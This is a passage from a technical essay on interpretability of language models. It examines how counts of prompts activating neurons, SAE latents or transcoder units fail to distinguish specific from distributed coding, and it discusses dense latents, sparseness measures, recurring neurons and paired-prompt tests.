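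The study also identified token-frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from token frequencies in general text. In the control, ablating such a neuron while holding the frequency component of the scores fixed had a smaller effect on the loss than ablation alone. One neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the scores of common tokens, yet this brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies because the model otherwise overpredicts those tokens.

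Later tests partly support the proposed mechanism for entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined a GPT-2 Medium model with its normalisation steps replaced by fixed linear ones. Mean-ablating its three strongest entropy neurons no longer had an effect. The effect was also weaker in a control model that had the same kind of extra training but kept its normalisation, so training may account for part of the change.

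*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. Entropy neurons may also do more than adjust confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing them shifted some answers from facts learned in training to statements in the prompt. The shifts were small, at 2% to 6% in four models, but the overall change in Phi-1.5 was in the top 1% of results from removing 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

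Other follow-up work has focused on rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) describes a small group of last-layer neurons that gain an unusually large influence on rare tokens during training. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) found that such neurons are spread out and don't form separate modules.

Researchers chose these neurons by their weights or by the effect of removing them, not by prompt count. A last-layer neuron that is active on most prompts is a reasonable candidate for this kind of role, but the count alone isn't enough to show that it plays one.

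### Dense SAE latents

Because SAE training penalises activity, latents that are active very often may be a sign that something went wrong. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Because this is a share of tokens rather than prompts, a dense latent may not count as broadly shared under the last-token rule.

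The main experiment used an SAE for layer 25 and removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had far fewer dense latents. When the directions of an equal number of other latents were removed as a control, the new SAE still developed many dense ones. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

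This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the model's activations, because faulty training alone should have produced them again. The control matched the number of latents but probably removed less activity, since dense latents tend to account for more of it. Removing other directions with the same total variance would be a stricter control.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a variable that can be positive or negative. If one latent is active on 55% of tokens and its opposite on 40%, and they are never active together, then one of the two is active on 95% of tokens. A census that counts them separately may put both in the partially or broadly shared class, even though together they represent one variable that is almost always active. Checking frequently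 active latents for opposites before classifying them can prevent this.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six kinds:

| Kind | What it follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text, which differs between texts | Steering moves the output towards that idea in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
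| Nullspace | Directions that hardly affect token scores, some of which control confidence | Over 0.2 of the input weights' length lies in the ten weakest directions of the scoring matrix |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
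| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Several of these units are consistent with tracking a graded variable. Position is always relevant to the next token, so tracking it is useful at every token. One nullspace pair closely tracks the output entropy. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy, but the effect was much smaller when the normalisation scale was frozen, as it is for entropy neurons.

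Context-binding latents are the most difficult for a census. In one text, one side of a pair followed casino facts and the other followed the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair followed healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one side of such pairs and had a second language model judge whether the output matched the examples for that side. For the best pairs, the second model found 2–5% of outputs unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents may represent whatever the current text is about, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they represent an abstract property that is hard to describe.

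The six kinds cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others may be mixtures of narrow features. The retraining experiment can't rule this out, because removing a mixture's directions also removes the mixture. Some very frequently active latents point along the SAE's constant term, so they may partly represent an offset.

### Activation rates of neurons in Gemma 2 2B

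An informal forum report suggests that MLP neurons in the same model are dense too. In its data, typical neurons exceed the activation threshold on 10–25% of tokens, which would make them dense by the cut-off for latents. The exploratory work took about 20 hours and recorded the output of the gated nonlinearity at each token for all 239,616 MLP neurons.

The prompts were "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and five related sentences about Dallas, Austin and Texas. A neuron that responds only to American places could be active on a quarter of these tokens and on almost none in ordinary text. Elsewhere, the report gives an average of 9.5% for neurons in general, slightly below the range it reports here. The rates also depend on a chosen threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with those of JumpReLU latents. Measuring the rates on varied text at several thresholds would give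 a more useful figure.

The report offers a practical way to find possible constant offsets. It compares two prompts that differ in one detail, such as Dallas versus San Francisco, and calculates each neuron's change in activation and its gradient, which estimates how much a small change in activation would affect the choice between two answers. Many neurons had a large gradient but nearly the same activation on both prompts, and copying their activations from one prompt to the other had little effect. An all-shared neuron that shows this pattern on many pairs of prompts would be a good candidate for the zero and mean ablations.

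## What the counts say about specific and distributed coding

Two layers can have identical prompt counts and still represent the same prompts in completely different ways.

### Two codes with the same counts

Suppose a census uses 120 prompts, each about a different concept, such as an apple, a hammer or a violin. The concepts fall into eight categories of 15, including fruit, tools and musical instruments.

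Layer A has eight units, one for each category. The fruit unit is active only on the 15 fruit prompts, which are 12.5% of all the prompts.

Layer B has 16 units and represents each concept by a different pair of them. Sixteen units form (16 × 15)/2 = 120 pairs, one for each of the 120 concepts. Units 1 and 2 might represent apple, and units 1 and 3 might represent hammer. The pairs are unrelated to the categories. Each unit belongs to 15 pairs, so it is also active on 12.5% of the prompts.

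The units in layer A have specific triggers and layer B uses distributed coding, but the counts don't distinguish the two layers. Every unit in both layers has a prompt count of 15 and is classed as partially shared. The column sums don't help either, because each prompt activates 12.5% of the units in both layers (one of eight in layer A and two of 16 in layer B).

Tests of selectivity, co-activation, decoding and ablation can distinguish specific from distributed coding. The table reports selectivity and decoding as F1 scores. The F1 score combines precision (the share of activations that occur when the feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that cause activation), and is 1 for a perfect detector.

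| Measurement | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of one unit for fruit (F1) | 1 for the fruit unit | 0.125 on average |
| Prompts on which two given units are both active | 0 | 1 |
| Identifying apple from the best single unit (F1) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Identifying apple from the best two units (F1) | 0.125 | 1 |
| Prompts affected by ablating one unit | 15, all from one category | 15, usually from several categories |

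A unit's measured selectivity depends on which features one tests. Someone who tested only individual concepts would give units in both layers a score of 0.125 and miss the fruit unit's perfect score.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied the decoding test to more than 100 features in older language models. They trained classifiers that could use at most k neurons and varied k. If a feature is hard to identify from one neuron but easy to identify from several, the model may be using distributed coding. However, there are two other possible explanations:

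- The feature may be a union of narrower ones. A model could have a separate neuron for each sport and no neuron for athletes in general. Co-activation can reveal this, because each athlete would activate only one of the neurons.
- The feature may be a combination of simpler ones. A classifier could identify living female soccer players from three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Co-activation doesn't help here, because all three neurons are active together, as they would be in a distributed code.

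The choice of comparison texts also affects these scores. One neuron in the study had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the comparison texts to lower the score much.

### Lifetime and population sparseness

Neuroscientists use two measures of sparseness that take the strength of activity into account. Lifetime sparseness describes one unit over many inputs. If the unit's activations on P inputs are r₁ to r_P (absolute values, if some are negative), then

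S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/P)

S is 0 if the unit is equally active on every input and 1 if it is active on only one. Population sparseness applies the same formula to one input across many units, replacing P with the number of units.

Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness can differ greatly. If the same ten units in a layer of 100 are equally active on every input, the population sparseness is 0.91, but each active unit has a lifetime sparseness of 0. Lifetime sparseness is undefined for a unit that is inactive on every input, because the formula divides by zero, so a census has to leave such units out and report how many there are.

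Lifetime sparseness can differ between units that have the same count. A unit with an activation of 1 on 119 prompts and 20 on the remaining one is all-shared at a threshold of 0.5, and its lifetime sparseness is 0.70. A unit with an activation of 1 on all 120 prompts is also all-shared, but its sparseness is 0.

Neither measure separates layer A from layer B. Every unit in both layers has a lifetime sparseness of 0.88. The population sparseness is 1 in layer A and 0.93 in layer B, but this difference comes only from the formula's correction for the number of units.

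### Rare activity with unrelated triggers

A unit can be inactive on nearly every prompt in a census without having one specific trigger. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a compound word, such as "prime factors", but not to either of its words in other combinations. For each of 21 compound words, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

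This neuron, like the one that responds to both citations and Korean text, could count as specific in a small census. Its strongest activations could also be misleading. When the researchers ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Together, several such neurons can still identify a phrase. Suppose "social security" gives each of three neurons an activation of 3, while any other phrase gives one of them an activation of 5 and the other two 0. No single neuron identifies "social security", but the three activations sum to 9 for this phrase and 5 for any other. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other text they examined.

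This method suits phrases because only one phrase of a given length can end at any position. Layer B's activations could be ambiguous when features occur together. If a prompt mentions one concept coded by units 1 and 2 and another coded by units 3 and 4, all four units are active. A concept coded by units 1 and 3 and another coded by units 2 and 4 would produce the same pattern, so later layers couldn't distinguish the two cases.

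Neuroscience has a similar problem with concept cells, which seem to respond to a single person or thing, such as Jennifer Aniston. A sampling argument from the debate over these cells also applies to activation censuses. Suppose a person recognises 20,000 things and researchers show them pictures of 100. A cell that responds to only one thing has a 0.5% chance of responding to one of the pictures. A cell that responds to 200 things has a 37% chance of responding to exactly one. If both kinds of cell were equally common, about 74 of every 75 cells that responded to exactly one picture would also respond to 199 things that weren't shown.

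A unit that counts as specific on 100 prompts probably has other triggers outside the prompt set, unless units with only one trigger are far more common than units with more than one.

### Frequent activity that varies in strength

A unit active on nearly every prompt may still distinguish between them. In an exploratory study, *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave 85 statements to Gemma 3 4B and recorded SAE latents in layer 12 at the last token. The statements were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (open questions that involve no contradiction).

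Several latents were active on nearly every prompt, but their average strength differed across the four classes. Two were strongest on coherent statements and another two on contradictions. Counting the prompts that activate each latent would not reveal these differences, as with other graded variables.

However, these latents may not represent coherence or contradiction. Lee used the same 85 prompts to select them and to display their activity, and the activation strength of some closely tracked the overall magnitude of the model's state. Testing the latents on new statements would show whether the differences persist.

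Lee also found a latent that was active on three of the 32 paradoxes (9%) and on nothing else. Under the any-prompt rule for groups, it would count as specific to paradoxes. But if a latent were active on three random statements, there would be a 5% chance of all three being paradoxes, and the SAE had 16,384 latents, so one could fit this pattern by chance. The three prompts could also be versions of the same paradox, because each paradox appears in four wordings.

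### Evidence for specific units

Some neurons seem to have specific triggers. In the middle layers of their models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the context of a whole passage, such as French text or patent documents. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. They suggest that such features are important enough to have their own neurons, which avoids interference.

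Ablation supports this. Setting one French neuron to zero in a model with 70 million parameters raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%, perhaps because larger models have more neurons that respond to French.

Even these neurons don't match human categories exactly. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons were inactive on comments. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other, very rare triggers.

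Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied newer and larger models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran pairs of language models on about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart.

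The number of recurring neurons R grew with the number of neurons N according to

R = c·N^α

where α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls by 60%. If specific units follow the same pattern, a census that reports only percentages will show a decline in a class that is actually growing. Untrained models had few matches, and the number didn't rise consistently with size.

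Recurring neurons also became more selective in larger models. For language models, though, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity from each neuron's output vector, by calculating how strongly the vector's similarity to the vocabulary was concentrated on a few tokens. A neuron could promote only a few tokens and still respond to many kinds of text, so this measure can't replace a test of what activates the neuron.

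One recurring neuron responds to JavaScript. Using its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages gave an F1 score of 0.98. A non-recurring neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. This is a single example chosen for its clear trigger, so it shows how specific a recurring neuron can be but not how specific most are.

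Dravid and colleagues explain the growth in R with a model in which features compete for neurons. It maximises

w₁·log(1 + s₁) + w₂·log(1 + s₂) + …

subject to s₁ + s₂ + … ≤ κN. Here wᵣ is the importance of the feature ranked r, sᵣ measures how far one neuron represents that feature alone, and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating an already well-isolated feature further brings little benefit. If importance falls with rank as r^−β, the number of well-isolated features grows as N^(1/β). With β = 2, four times as many neurons would isolate twice as many features, while the less important ones would share neurons.

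In this model, specific units and distributed coding coexist at every size. Superposition is an assumption of the model, so the model can't be independent evidence for it.

The verb experiment by Arora and colleagues provides causal evidence. About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons, reproduced its choice of verb, and about 100 were enough to control the choice. The researchers counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

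However, the few units a task depends on may not be specific to it. In layer B, two units are enough to identify any concept, but each also helps represent 14 others. Showing that the verb neurons have specific triggers would require examining when they are active on other text.

Arora and colleagues also found a neuron with a clearer individual role. On 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing this neuron's activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence of what the neuron does on these questions, but the neuron may have other roles on other prompts.

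### Evidence for distributed coding

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups of neurons that are active together. They approximated a table of MLP activations A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group of neurons, and Y contains each group's strength at each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method rebuilds the activations by adding groups. For each group, the method keeps only the neurons with the largest weights.

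The groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. The five weekdays shared more neurons with one another than with Saturday and Sunday. To test what these neurons do, Shafran and colleagues amplified them in GPT-2 Large after the words "I think that". Amplifying the shared core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of other days in 40 of 42 cases.

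If a census used one prompt for each day of the week and the neurons followed this pattern, the core neurons would be all-shared and each day's own neurons would be specific. The representation of Monday would include neurons from both classes, so a large specific class and a large all-shared class can be parts of the same distributed code.

This experiment shows what the neurons can do when amplified, which may differ from what they do on ordinary text. Shafran and colleagues also tested the method only with fewer than 500 groups, so it is unknown whether it would find equally clear groups for finer distinctions.

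Networks trained to describe a model's activations, such as transcoders, provide further evidence, because some of their units have clear triggers that no individual neuron has. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder units on 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they selected the best neuron and the best transcoder unit, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. The transcoder unit's text did for 75.6% of phrases, and the neuron's text did for almost none. This fits the earlier finding that models represent phrases by combinations of neurons.

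The neurons still did well on a standard test, with an average AUC of 0.988, which means an occurrence of the phrase ranks above a comparison text 98.8% of the time. If the same figure held for individual tokens in ordinary text, about 12,000 of every million other tokens would rank above a typical occurrence of the phrase. If the phrase occurs ten times in a million tokens, a neuron with this score would mostly respond to other tokens.

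Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how much the model itself uses such features. Transcoder units that don't match a neuron vary more between training runs and contribute little to describing how the MLP block responds to small changes in its input. Finding a clear trigger for a learned unit is therefore weaker evidence of distributed coding than ablating the neurons themselves.

### What few inactive neurons can show

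Wang and colleagues took the small number of permanently inactive neurons in BLOOMZ as a sign of distributed knowledge. We can test this reasoning by adding a layer C to the 120-concept example, with 120 units, one for each concept.

With all 120 prompts, none of the three layers has an inactive unit. With a random 60 of them, half the units in layer C are inactive. In layers A and B, the chance that a given unit is inactive is about one in 90,000, because each unit there responds to 15 concepts.

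A small number of inactive units shows that most units are activated by something in the prompts. If the prompts leave out many of the concepts, this is evidence against a layer like C. But it can't distinguish broad detectors from distributed coding, since layers A and B give the same result.

Many inactive units don't rule out distributed coding either. Adding 100 unused units to layer B would make most of the layer permanently inactive but leave the code unchanged.

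One could test whether knowledge of a fact is distributed by ablating neurons individually and in groups, then measuring the damage to that fact and to unrelated ones. If removing one neuron damages only that fact, the neuron probably has a specific role. If only removing a group causes damage, and its members also contribute to other facts, distributed coding is more likely. Testing the other facts is important because redundant neurons could also cause damage only when removed together.

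### Different units, different classes

The classes also depend on which units one counts. This is especially clear with SAEs, because researchers choose the number of latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, each of which converts a whole text into one vector.

Each SAE allowed at most k latents to be active on a text. With m latents, the average latent is therefore active on at most k/m of the texts. The table applies this limit to a census of 100 texts.

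| Latents (m) | Maximum active per text (k) | Highest possible average activation rate | Average prompt count out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 6.25% | 6.25 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 0.78% | 0.78 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 0.39% | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.10% | 0.10 |

The smallest and largest SAEs use the same embedding model. In the smallest, the average latent can be active on about six texts and count as partially shared. In the largest, at least 90% of latents must be non-activated, because 100 texts can activate at most 12,800 of them.

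Peng and colleagues report that larger SAEs have about as many latents for broad features as smaller ones do, plus a longer tail of latents for narrow features. If 500 latents represented broad features at every size, their share would fall from 12% in an SAE with 4,096 latents to 0.4% in one with 131,072. As with recurring neurons, it helps to report the number in each class as well as the percentage.

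About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. Some of the others mixed unrelated topics. One responded to data transformation, the Transformers films and electrical transformers, which activated separate latents in the largest SAE. A census would therefore count one latent active on all three topics in the smaller SAE, but could find a specific latent for each in the largest.

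A general latent can also split into narrower ones in a larger SAE and reappear in a still larger one. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all the tested words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and three narrower latents responded to these instead. In much larger SAEs, a general "a" latent became easier to find again. But the general latent was no longer harder to find at intermediate sizes when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text (k) as the largest ones. The class of a latent may therefore depend on k as well as on the number of latents.

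Transcoders allow a more direct comparison with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder units have input and output directions close to those of a single neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these neuron-like units made up 5.9% to 37.1% of transcoder units, depending on model size, but 57.9% to 82.8% of activations. A transcoder would therefore seem much more similar to the original neurons if we counted activations instead of units.

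A neuron and the transcoder unit that matches it can fall into different classes. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron-like transcoder unit fired about a third as often as its neuron. If a neuron is active on three of 100 prompts and its transcoder unit on only one of those three, the neuron is classed as partially shared and the transcoder unit as specific.

Retraining can also change the census. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. About 30% of units had a close match in the other transcoder at a width of about 32,000 units, but only about 2% did at a width of a million. Most matching units were neuron-like. These match rates are compatible with the higher figure from Peng and colleagues, who measured what share of a small SAE's latents survived in larger ones and found that latents for common features were more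 likely to survive.

For a census of SAE latents or transcoder units, it is therefore worth repeating the count with another width and another training run.

### Prompts that differ in one respect

Researchers can test interesting units from a census on prompts that change one thing at a time. Arora and colleagues did this with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which differ only in number. A neuron that responds differently to the two prompts in many such pairs is responding to number or to something closely tied to it, such as the final "s".

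Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use a looser version of paired prompts for units of a cross-layer transcoder, each of which can contribute to several later layers. For each original prompt, a language model writes four or five "probe prompts" with a similar structure but different names or concepts. Several words can change at once, but the prompts can still expose a wrong interpretation of a unit.

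On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one unit seemed to detect the word "is". On the probe prompts, it also activated on "the" and "as", most strongly on "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo conclude that it helps the model produce the word "capital". The unit also activated on "is" before "Austin" in one probe, so it may be involved in naming capitals more generally. A census of only the original prompt would record a single activation, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

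Birardi and Paulo checked their interpretations by grouping units with similar roles, then suppressing the groups for one state and amplifying those for another. This switched the model's answer to the other state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Using random units from the same layers switched it in 0.7% of pairs, and using units chosen for their high influence switched it in 4.2%. Success rates varied by subject and were 77.8% for book authors but only 18.9% for painters. For each pair, they counted the best result from several combinations of groups and amplification strengths, so a single fixed setting would succeed less often.

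A stricter test for a census would replace one word in a sentence and compare how strongly each unit activates, as well as which units are active. In the 120-concept example, replacing "apple" with "pear" changes no units in layer A, because both are fruit, but changes two or four units in layer B. Replacing "apple" with "hammer" changes two units in each layer. The fruit swap alone distinguishes the layers, even though every unit in both has a prompt count of 15.
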